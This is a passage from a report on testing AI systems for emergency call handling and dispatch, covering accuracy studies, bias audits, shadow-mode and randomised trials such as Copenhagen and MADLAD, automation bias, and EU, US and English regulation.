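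A high risk of bias means that the way researchers chose patients, defined outcomes or analysed the data could have distorted the result. It does not prove that a model is bad, but some of the reported scores are hard to interpret. One model got 19 of 20 test cases right (95%), which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 75%. Another scored 92.3% for choosing ambulance routes, but the study did not clearly define a correct route. A third was slightly less accurate than the dispatchers, at 75.0% against 76.8%.

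Speech recognition was often a weak point. In one study, the best of three speech models had a word error rate of 42%. On simulated French calls, a model trained on similar calls had a rate of 16%, compared with 36% for a general-purpose model. These rates do not measure how much harm the errors would do. As Wenstrup and colleagues point out, a transcript that drops every "um" can have a worse error rate than one that loses only "haemorrhage". Testers should separately count errors in addresses, numbers, symptoms, weapons and the word "not".

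The review left out conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears, and a single reviewer assessed bias. It also could not include tests that suppliers keep private. A supplier may well have validated its product at another centre, but a buyer should ask for the full results, including how many emergencies the test contained and who decided the outcomes.

### Errors that averages hide

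A good overall score can hide poor results for some callers. The Copenhagen stroke program found 66.3% of strokes in people aged 65 or over but only 54.1% in younger adults. It found nearly the same share of strokes in men and women, but 28.1% of its alerts for men were correct, compared with 21.9% for women. Wenstrup and colleagues had no data on language, accent or ethnicity, so they could not check results for those groups. Hildt (2025) reports in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that Copenhagen's cardiac arrest program had limitations with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish.

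To compare groups, testers need to count the emergencies recognised in each group as well as those missed. A language barrier was present in 23% of the cardiac arrests that program missed, but how often it fails when there is a barrier can't be calculated without the number of such arrests it recognised. Testers should label every emergency in the sample by language, the patient's age and sex, and whether the caller is the patient, a relative, a health worker or a stranger.

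Even a large set of calls can include too few from a small group to measure the system's accuracy for that group. In the Copenhagen trial, only 25 of the 654 callers reporting a cardiac arrest could not get to the patient. A sensitivity of 85% measured on 25 calls could be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction. Testers can look for more such calls in older recordings or at other centres. If they still have too few, they should report that the system's performance for that group is unknown, because readers could easily take a lack of evidence to mean that the system makes no errors.

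Researchers can also use paired calls to look for unequal treatment. Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of short police-call transcripts that were identical except for one detail about a person's religious appearance, gender or race. They had 11 language models assign each call one of five priority levels, in English and Mandarin Chinese, and ran each test 30 times, which produced 19,800 outputs. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones have since appeared.

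The detail changed the assigned priority by an average of only 0.015 levels when the call described violence in progress, but by 0.207 levels in ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument. All 34 cases in which a model's average priority moved by half a level or more came from ambiguous calls, so a test set of obvious emergencies would have missed the problem.

Averaging across languages would have hidden another part of it:

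| Detail that changed | Average change in English (levels) | Average change in Mandarin (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The table doesn't show the direction of the changes, which was not always what people might expect. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority of the call about an abandoned bag in a subway station but lowered that of the call about the man at the monument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the monument call by 1.7 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin. If testers let increases and decreases cancel out, a model could look fair while treating both calls inconsistently.

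The audit's 19,800 outputs cover only 15 situations, and the repeats changed little except the caller's opening and closing words. The audit also measured consistency, not correctness. Every model gave the calls about violence in progress the second-highest priority level, even though the researchers had written one of them, a hostage situation with casualties, to represent the highest. The code is public, so a centre can reuse the method with ambiguous calls from its own area and in the languages its callers speak. An experienced operator should first decide the right priority for each pair, so that the test can detect a model that is consistently wrong.

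Translation can fail even when the system officially supports the caller's language. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that had introduced automatic translation for text messages, advertised as covering 55 languages. Two native speakers tested it. The Arabic version was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. The Nepali version recognised only the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and one tester did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

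The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and no human translator checked the messages during or after an incident. People who texted were not told that a machine was translating, and could not see the translation or which language it had detected, so they had little chance to correct a mistake. The visit was an informal trial, so it cannot provide an error rate, but one afternoon with two speakers revealed problems that were not apparent from the list of 55 languages.

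The centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, so overall accuracy would barely fall even if a translation tool produced useless translations for all of them. The tool should be compared with the interpreters, because it may be better than no translation but still worse than the service callers already have.

To test translation, a centre should ask native speakers to write messages as they would on their own phones, with slang, misspellings and a mixture of languages. Qualified translators can then check whether the translations of both the callers' messages and the operators' replies preserve the place, the danger and the number of people. Testing 300 messages in each of 55 languages would take 16,500 messages, so it makes sense to begin with the languages local callers use most and switch the tool off for untested languages.

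### What simulated callers can show

Recorded calls are suitable for testing software that listens to an operator's conversation. Software that talks to callers has to be tested with actors or programs playing the caller, because the replies in a recording are fixed. If an AI assistant asks, "Is he breathing?" when the original operator asked for the address, the recorded reply is still the street name.

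In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency calls with one language model playing the caller and another the dispatcher. Four physicians assessed 100 of the simulated cases. The dispatcher program involved the right other services, such as police or fire, in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%. This shows that a program can follow a dispatch procedure through a whole conversation. It is much weaker evidence about real callers, because the researchers built the patients from hospital records and matched the callers' language to only five real 911 transcripts. Hospital records omit people who die before reaching hospital or never need to go.

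The caller and dispatcher programs received the same five transcripts and used the same medical reference material, so the simulated caller may describe symptoms in just the terms that the dispatcher expects. Software rated 90.4% of the conversations' emotional content as neutral. Calm callers are common in real emergencies, but a test also needs callers who scream, argue, whisper or put down the phone to help someone.

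Simulated calls are most useful for checking how the system behaves in situations that testers can specify exactly. Testers can place 200 calls at once, drop the line halfway through an address, or have a caller with a noise complaint mention a knife. They can also repeat a rare emergency in several accents and change one fact at a time. Because they know the right response to each call, they can check whether the system transferred the caller, how long it took and what information reached the operator.

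Actors should make some of the simulated calls over ordinary phones, because a simulation that passes text between two programs skips the microphone, the phone network and the speech recognition. The actors need a set of facts to reveal rather than a full script, because with a script they will answer more neatly than real callers do. Programs can make the many calls needed for a surge test.

Testers should leave simulated calls out when measuring sensitivity, because the people who write them choose how common each emergency is and how clearly callers describe it. Testers can check how realistic the calls are by recreating some recorded emergencies with actors or programs and running the system on both versions. If it recognises 95% of the recreated cardiac arrests but only 80% of the originals, the simulated calls are too easy.

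## Trials with working operators

A system that does well on recordings and simulated calls may not improve dispatch, because an operator decides what to do with its advice. The advice helps only when the operator would have been wrong, the software is right, and the operator follows it. Wrong advice does harm when an operator who would have been right follows it.

Suppose operators working alone get 800 of 1,000 decisions right, and the software alone would get 850 right. On 130 calls only the software is right, and on 80 only the operator is. If operators follow a share a of the advice on those 130 calls and a share b on those 80, the number of correct decisions is

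800 + 130a − 80b

| Right advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 800 |
| 50% | 50% | 825 |
| 100% | 100% | 850 |
| 90% | 20% | 901 |
| 30% | 60% | 791 |

Operators who always follow the software's advice are only as accurate as the software, while those who can tell right advice from wrong do better than the software alone. In the last row, the software is more accurate than the operators but makes their decisions worse. That could happen if operators accept its mistakes because they look plausible and dismiss its most useful alerts because they look odd, such as an alert for cardiac arrest just after the caller has said the patient is breathing.

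A trial with physicians showed that access to an accurate model can make little difference to how well people perform. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

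A centre should study its operators' reactions to the software in stages, and let the software influence real calls only in the last one. In the first stage, called shadow mode, the software runs on live calls but operators don't see its output. Operators then use it on simulated calls, where wrong advice cannot hurt anyone. If the results are good enough, a randomised trial compares live calls handled with and without the advice.

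### What shadow mode can measure

Lee and colleagues' review includes two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. In both, operators did not see the software's output in about half of the cases. Those cases show what a centre can learn from running software in shadow mode, with its output hidden from operators.

In Copenhagen, the hidden alert for cardiac arrest came an average of 80 seconds into the call. Operators, who could not see it, recognised the arrest about 22 seconds later, so showing them the alert could have saved about that much time on average. They missed 32 of the 336 arrests that had a hidden alert, so following every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. In Sweden, dispatchers who could not see the software's ranking of patients still chose its top patient 54% of the time, so seeing the ranking could have changed at most 46%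 of their decisions. If shadow mode shows that operators nearly always reach the same decision as the software just as quickly, the centre can save the cost of a trial.

Shadow mode also tests the equipment. The Copenhagen system went down because its servers were too small for the load, and a few weeks of shadow mode at full volume would probably have exposed this. The trial should include nights, weekends and at least one surge.

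Accuracy measured in shadow mode may change once operators see the output, because the software often analyses their speech as well as the caller's. An operator who sees an alert may ask again whether the patient is breathing, and that question can raise the software's score further. The centre also has to decide who will review the hidden alerts, and how soon. A review the next morning is too late for a cardiac arrest, but it might still help a patient whom an operator wrongly told to stay at home.

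### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The program was trained on calls from 2014, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, 2021), so it is much older than today's speech recognition and language models. Its age matters less for the trial's main lesson, which is about the people who saw the alerts.

The program recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed the threshold, the system randomly either showed the operator an alert on the main screen or only logged it. Operators could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

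The program flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were randomly assigned. Operators saw the alert on 2,581 calls, and the system hid it on the other 2,661. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded the false alerts, about 82% of the total, along with repeat calls and calls made after someone had started chest compressions. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
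|---|---|---|
| Operator recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Operator started instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.15 for recognition). Operators who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it, almost the same as the 22 seconds for operators who did not see it.

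The alerts may still have been useful. A rough calculation puts their true effect on recognition between two percentage points worse and seven points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten points, the gap between the program and the operators in an earlier study. But operators recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests without help, so a ten-point gain was impossible. The earlier gap was measured across all arrests, while the trial included only those the program had flagged, which tended to be easier for people to recognise too. The trial would have needed about 3,500 arrests, or roughly seven years at the rate it collected them, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 90.5% to 93.1%.

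Only flagged calls entered the draw, so the trial also could not measure how operators were affected when the program missed an arrest and gave no alert. An operator who has come to rely on alerts might be slower to suspect an arrest without one, but the trial had no comparison group working without the program to test this. The main analysis excluded false alerts after the draw, so it could not show how often they led operators to send needless ambulances.

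The same operators also handled calls in both groups. If alerts taught them to notice signs of cardiac arrest, they could have used that knowledge on calls with hidden alerts, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. Zicari reports that the developers had not tried to measure patient survival because that would have taken several centres or about eight years.

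### The MADLAD trial in Sweden

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the MADLAD trial, a Swedish test of software that helps operators decide which of several waiting patients should get the next free ambulance. The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at dispatch centres in Uppsala and, for the last six months, Västmanland. The two regions had 32 ambulances between them at peak hours.

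All the patients were adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance, but not one with lights and sirens. When an ambulance became free and at least two patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen. In about half of these situations, the software marked the patient it ranked as highest risk, and in the rest it stored the ranking without showing it. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

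The software used 2,367 variables, including age, sex, and the nurses' answers and notes, to predict outcomes such as an abnormal first examination or an admission to hospital. Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score, which summarises how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was highest, or tied for highest, when crews took their first readings. The software had not learned to predict this score, which kept it from having an unfair advantage over the dispatchers.

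Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sicker patient 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the software almost doubled the dispatchers' small margin over chance. Choosing the sickest of several low-priority patients by phone is hard for both people and software.

The dispatchers used the advice. They chose the software's top-ranked patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the ranking, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Agreement rose by 27 percentage points, but correct choices rose by less than six points because the ranking was often wrong or the patients were about equally ill. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following the ranking every time would have raised correct choices to 72.2%.

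The marker was red when the software was confident and orange when it was not. Dispatchers effectively ignored the colour, following the marker 81.7% of the time when it was red and 80.3% when it was orange. Yet the colour was useful, because the top-ranked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones.

Dispatchers also decided faster with the software, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned to compare decision times. The difference could be a real gain in efficiency, or it could mean that dispatchers discussed the patients less with the nurses, which the trial did not measure.

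The main result is fragile. The trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations because one of the researchers needed the data for a doctoral thesis. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 limit, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.28 began at 1.00, the value for no effect. About 4% to 5% of the vital signs were missing. Spangler and colleagues filled them in with a statistical method that involves chance, and changing its random starting number could change whether the result was significant.

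Some dispatchers may also have repeated the random assignment to see the software's ranking. The trial assigned 969 situations to the software group and 876 to the group without advice, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. In 350 cases, the dispatcher compared the same patients again before any ambulance left, and 200 of those cases had started in the group without advice. The researchers had written code to keep repeated comparisons in the same group, but dispatchers could get around it by adding another patient. The researchers excluded the cases they identified, and the patients in the two groups were similar, so any distortion is probably small.

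Dispatchers chose which situations to include, and only 4,207 of the 51,782 patients who might have qualified entered the draw. The trial therefore gives little evidence about situations that dispatchers thought unsuitable, and none about more urgent patients. The operators were nurses, who may need less help than call-takers without clinical training. The advice changed what dispatchers did and probably improved their choices slightly among low-priority patients.

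### Why operators ignore advice or follow it too readily

Several differences between the trials could explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed the software so much more. They asked for its advice when they had to choose, often between patients who seemed about equally ill. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation and was wrong four times out of five.

Alert fatigue, or ignoring alerts because so many have been false, is therefore a natural explanation for the Copenhagen result. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* supports this explanation with evidence from another field. In about 3,000 colonoscopies, doctors used one of two programs that point out growths in the bowel, or neither. Both programs were extremely sensitive, but only the one with fewer false alarms led doctors to find significantly more growths. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of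 Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital patients who wear monitors, found that frequent false alerts led some nurses to ignore alarms or switch them off.

Copenhagen had about 65 operators, and each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, of which about seven were real. That is too few to overwhelm anyone, but it may be enough for operators to learn that the next alert will probably be false.

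Operators may also have distrusted the program for other reasons. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, point out that it did not show which words had triggered an alert or its level of confidence, so operators could not easily judge whether to believe it. Zicari suggests that they may have seen it as a way to expose their mistakes. Hospital staff and other experts raised a similar concern in *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, naming software that seemed to measure doctors' competence as one source of distrust. The Copenhagen researchers had introduced the program in hour-long sessions at four staff meetings, followed by a month in which operators saw every alert. They later said they should have provided more training.

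These explanations remain untested, and the trial's figures suggest a simpler one, that operators were about to recognise most of the arrests that triggered alerts anyway. The group that saw alerts missed 22 arrests. It would have missed about 30 at the other group's rate, so the alerts may have prevented about eight misses, although that difference could be due to chance. Amann and colleagues write that operators "rarely adequately acted" on alerts, but the trial cannot show how often operators who recognised an arrest had followed the alert and how often they had recognised it on their own.

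Training operators to comply more could create the opposite problem, automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

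People sometimes accept advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 health workers, mostly nurses, 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. The participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted 50% of them, and they rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right. Nobody judged the same cases without advice, so some participants might have made the same errors on their own.

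General training in AI may not be enough protection either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Physicians whose chatbot suggestions contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those given correct suggestions, even though consulting the chatbot was optional.

If a centre reduces false alerts, its operators may therefore go from ignoring alerts to trusting them too much. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* raises the possibility that staff will accept more accurate AI alerts automatically, though the study did not test this. The same people can also both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on diagnosing ear infections, medical students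 were the most likely to be misled by wrong advice and also the most likely to keep a wrong answer after correct advice. Clinicians with at least 11 years' experience did best on both measures. Telling operators to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would not by itself help them distinguish good advice from bad.

The way a display presents AI advice might affect how much operators trust it. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Physicians did too, especially when they saw a language model's explanation first. An explanation could therefore reduce distrust but worsen automation bias. Withholding the AI's advice until the operator has made a judgement seems sensible for ranking low-priority patients, but it would remove the main benefit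 of an early cardiac arrest alert.

Warnings about reliability have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases, and the AI's advice contained planted errors in three of them. Physicians who saw the AI's general accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The Swedish dispatchers ignored their marker, perhaps because red and orange both look like warnings about the patient rather than about the software. Before relying on such a marker, a centre should check that its operators can explain what each colour means.

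### Planting wrong advice in simulations

Testers can measure automation bias by giving operators wrong advice on purpose, but only on simulated calls. Operators should know that the software may make mistakes, as it will in real use, but not which calls contain them.

| Planted error | Simulated call | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A needless alert | Someone has fainted but is now answering questions | Cardiac arrest responses that operators send |
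| No alert | The caller says the patient is breathing, then describes occasional gasps | Arrests that operators miss, compared with calls when the software is switched off |
| A priority that is too low | A whispering caller is hiding from an intruder | Operators who give the call routine priority |
| A wrong detail | The transcript of a call about a house fire shows a similar street name | Operators who send the engine to the wrong street |

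Other operators need to take the same calls without seeing the wrong advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions only in some. Without the suggestions, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations. Showing the suggestions raised that share to 74.6%.

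When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Only the difference, 17 percentage points, could be due to automation bias, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Consultations also took 10.7% longer with the assistant, and on an emergency line longer calls would keep other callers waiting. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

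A dispatch simulation would need more calls to settle the question. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 40% to 55%, testers need about 170 calls with the wrong advice visible and 170 with it hidden. Thirty operators could provide slightly more than that if each took six calls of each kind. If the advice were wrong on one call in five, each operator would have to take 60 calls to include those 12, or about six hours of work at six minutes a call. Testers would need a few more calls than this because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar.

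The order and frequency of the errors affect the results. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Testers can also start with correct suggestions, but after that the error rate should match the rate the centre measured in shadow mode. If four in five alerts from a cardiac arrest program are false, a simulation with mostly correct alerts would make operators trust the program more than they would at work. Testers should also wait until the end to give operators their results, unless operators will receive similar feedback in real use. In Copenhagen, ambulance crews had no regular way to tell operators how their calls had turned out.

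A centre could give every operator the same emergencies by using software like *Sim911* (2024), which provides AI callers for training American dispatchers. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, a small study in Spain, six untrained people phoned the regional emergency centre about a simulated cardiac arrest, and working dispatchers guided them through compressions on a manikin. Recognising the arrest took from 50 seconds to 3 minutes 48 seconds. Because calls can differ this much, each operator should work both with and without the decision support, so that testers do not credit the advice with a difference that came from having faster operators in one group.

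Testers can also try remedies in the simulation before changing the live system. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, university students classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help, and a warning about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. A centre could show such a warning to half its operators and count how often each half follows wrong advice. It should also count rejections of correct advice, in case the warning merely makes people ignore the software.

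### Designing the trial and choosing what to measure

A live trial should include every relevant call, whether or not the software flags it. Researchers can do this by switching the advice on and off for whole weeks chosen at random, then comparing all the emergencies that a registry later confirms. This measures the effect of the software failing to raise an alert as well as the effect of its alerts. Dispatchers also have no button to press again, though what they learn in one week may still affect their work in the next.

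The disadvantage is that calls in the same week resemble each other, so each adds less information. If a week has m emergencies and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, the trial needs about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many emergencies. Copenhagen had about 21 arrests a week, so a ρ of 0.01, chosen only for illustration, would increase the number by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 77.5% to 82.5% of all arrests, the trial would need about 2,000 arrests if calls were independent, or 2,400 in weekly blocks. A centre of Copenhagen's size would take a little over two years to collect them, and smaller centres would have to work together.

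The main comparison should keep every call in its randomly assigned group, even if the software was down or the operator ignored it. Otherwise the trial would measure how well the software works only when it is running and operators use it. Researchers also have to plan for patients who refuse to take part. Researchers in Sweden told patients about the study by post afterwards and dropped a whole situation from the analysis if one patient in it refused. This removed about one in six of the remaining situations.

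Before the trial starts, the centre should name one main outcome and publish the analysis plan. Other outcomes can show why the software helped or failed, and whether it harmed people the main outcome doesn't cover.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Confirmed emergencies that operators recognised, or situations in which the sickest patient went first |
| Speed | Seconds from the start of the call to recognition, first instructions, dispatch and arrival |
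| Response to advice | Right and wrong advice that operators followed, by experience and by month |
| Harm from advice | Emergencies that operators missed or downgraded after wrong advice or a missing alert |
| Other patients | Needless trips, time with no free unit, call length and waiting times for everyone else |
| Differences between callers | The main outcome by language, age and sex |
| Availability | Calls that the software processed in time, out of all calls |
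| Patients' health | Survival and recovery, combined across centres |

Researchers need to check how operators respond to advice throughout the trial, because trust can change with experience. In the Swedish trial, the odds that dispatchers followed the ranking fell by about 2% a month, but this could be due to chance. Independent reviewers should also be able to pause the trial if patients come to harm. The Swedish trial had a monitoring committee for this purpose, and it identified no safety incidents.

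Measuring how often and how quickly operators recognise cardiac arrests can show within months whether they use the advice, but these measures are only substitutes for patient outcomes. Faster recognition helps the patient only if the caller starts compressions sooner or the ambulance arrives earlier. In police and fire dispatch, the equivalent outcomes are whether the right units reached the scene sooner and whether anyone was hurt, including people at addresses where there was no emergency.

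## What laws and standards require, and how much testing is enough

The law mostly leaves suppliers and centres to judge how much testing is enough, so a centre could run every test described so far and still not know whether to do more. The rules below require risk assessments, records and human oversight, but none sets a maximum rate of misses or false alarms for dispatch AI.

### The EU AI Act

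The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes software to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. The same entry covers software that triages emergency patients, and software that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets the priority for dispatching them.

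The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for dispatch systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation was published nine days before the original start date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation's text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official European method for measuring accuracy.

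A centre gains only a little time by installing a system before the deadline. Older systems are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the language model inside a product could well count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

An AI system can be classified as high-risk even when an operator stays in charge. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes in this category software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker, and software that flags urgent calls in a queue but leaves a person to decide what to do about them. It excludes transcription software and training simulators.

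Transcription can be hard to distinguish from advice. In the draft's examples, software that picks out relevant keywords from a poor-quality call is not high-risk, but software that listens for keywords suggesting a medical emergency is. A tool that highlights "not breathing" in a transcript could match either description. The draft treats connected components as one system if their joint output influences a decision, so a centre that buys transcription and alerts together should assume that the whole package is high-risk.

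Non-emergency lines are harder to classify. The draft borrows a definition of emergency communication that depends on whether the caller is seeking emergency help. An assistant on a non-emergency number that has to recognise calls about heart attacks and transfer them evaluates some emergency calls, so it probably belongs on the list.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The dispatch centre is the deployer. The articles below come from the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

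| Duty | Who has it | What a tester can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Test before launch against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9) | Provider | The thresholds, and the date the provider chose them |
| Use data that suit the callers and the place (Article 10) | Provider | The number of test calls by region and language |
| State accuracy and known weaknesses in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Results for each group of callers |
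| Let operators override and stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | Results from simulations with planted errors |
| Resist attacks, including poisoned data and misleading inputs (Article 15) | Provider | The red team's report |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months and suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Centre | Who can suspend it on a night shift |
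| Assess the effect on people's rights before first use (Article 27) | Centre, if it provides a public service | The assessment sent to the national authority |

The Act requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it gives no numbers. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of dispatch systems on the Annex III list assess their own compliance, without an outside certification body. A provider could set a sensitivity target of 60%, reach it and declare that the system complies. A national authority might later object that 60% does not suit the system's purpose, but the system would already be in use.

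A dispatch centre that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency calls changes the chatbot's intended purpose. The centre then becomes a provider, perhaps without meaning to, and takes on a provider's duties, including testing.

RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a post by a company that sells crisis-management software, notes that the transparency rules still start on 2 August 2026, although other rules moved to 2027. Under the transparency rules, suppliers must design voice assistants so that callers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, alleges that for three years callers there did not know they were talking to a machine. The headline is wrong that there was no public disclosure, because the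 city's 911 district announced the project in 2023. But a press release does not inform someone calling about a crash that a machine is answering.

The 2026 amendments also make it easier to test for bias. They let providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when no other data would do, provided they protect the data and delete them afterwards. The researchers who tested Copenhagen's stroke program lacked such data.

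### When dispatch software is a medical device

Software that helps diagnose a patient can also be a medical device. In the EU, a cardiac arrest alert probably qualifies, but a tool that only extracts the address does not. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. The class rises to IIb if the resulting decisions could cause serious harm, and to III if they could cause death. A missed cardiac arrest can cause death, but a manufacturer may argue for a lower class because an operator makes the decision.

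An independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence for devices in class IIa or higher. Software that flags a cardiac arrest may therefore need outside review even if software that ranks reports of shootings does not. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, but it also proposes and justifies how much clinical evidence is enough, and the regulation sets no minimum sensitivity.

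In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional who can review the reasons for its advice and need not rely mainly on it. A cardiac arrest alert fits this exemption poorly, because many call-takers are not health professionals and nobody has time to review the reasoning while a patient is not breathing. A centre should ask the supplier whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the product and for what use, or why it believes the product is exempt.

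### Clinical safety standards in England

England has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product, such as an ambulance service. Both have their legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The standards do not cover police or fire control rooms.

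Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, record each hazard in a log from discovery to control, and then write a safety case report. The ambulance service can demand that report but must also make its own assessment under DCB0160, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS guidance site. This division of responsibility suits dispatch because a supplier cannot know how many ambulances a service has or how often its callers speak Welsh.

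The standards do not specify how many calls to test or how many misses to accept. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that they were written for predictable software with fixed logic and fit AI badly. The criticism is fair for their approach to testing, although London's 1992 failure shows that software with fixed rules can also behave unpredictably once people use it. A hazard log can include a learned model's miss rate, but only if the log's author knows to measure it.

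According to SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, the NHS has been reviewing both standards to take account of AI, and a consultation closed on 11 September 2026. 8fold Governance's *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that the NHS has pointed to AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument about a machine-learning model. AMLAS starts with the safety requirements for the whole service, then covers data, training, testing and installation. It sets out what a team should justify at each stage, but the team decides what error rate is acceptable.

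### American rules and industry standards

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act's entry on emergency calls. CISA advises centres to write an AI implementation plan and consider a risk assessment that covers data and cybersecurity. It also links to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations decide what to measure but does not specify what results to require.

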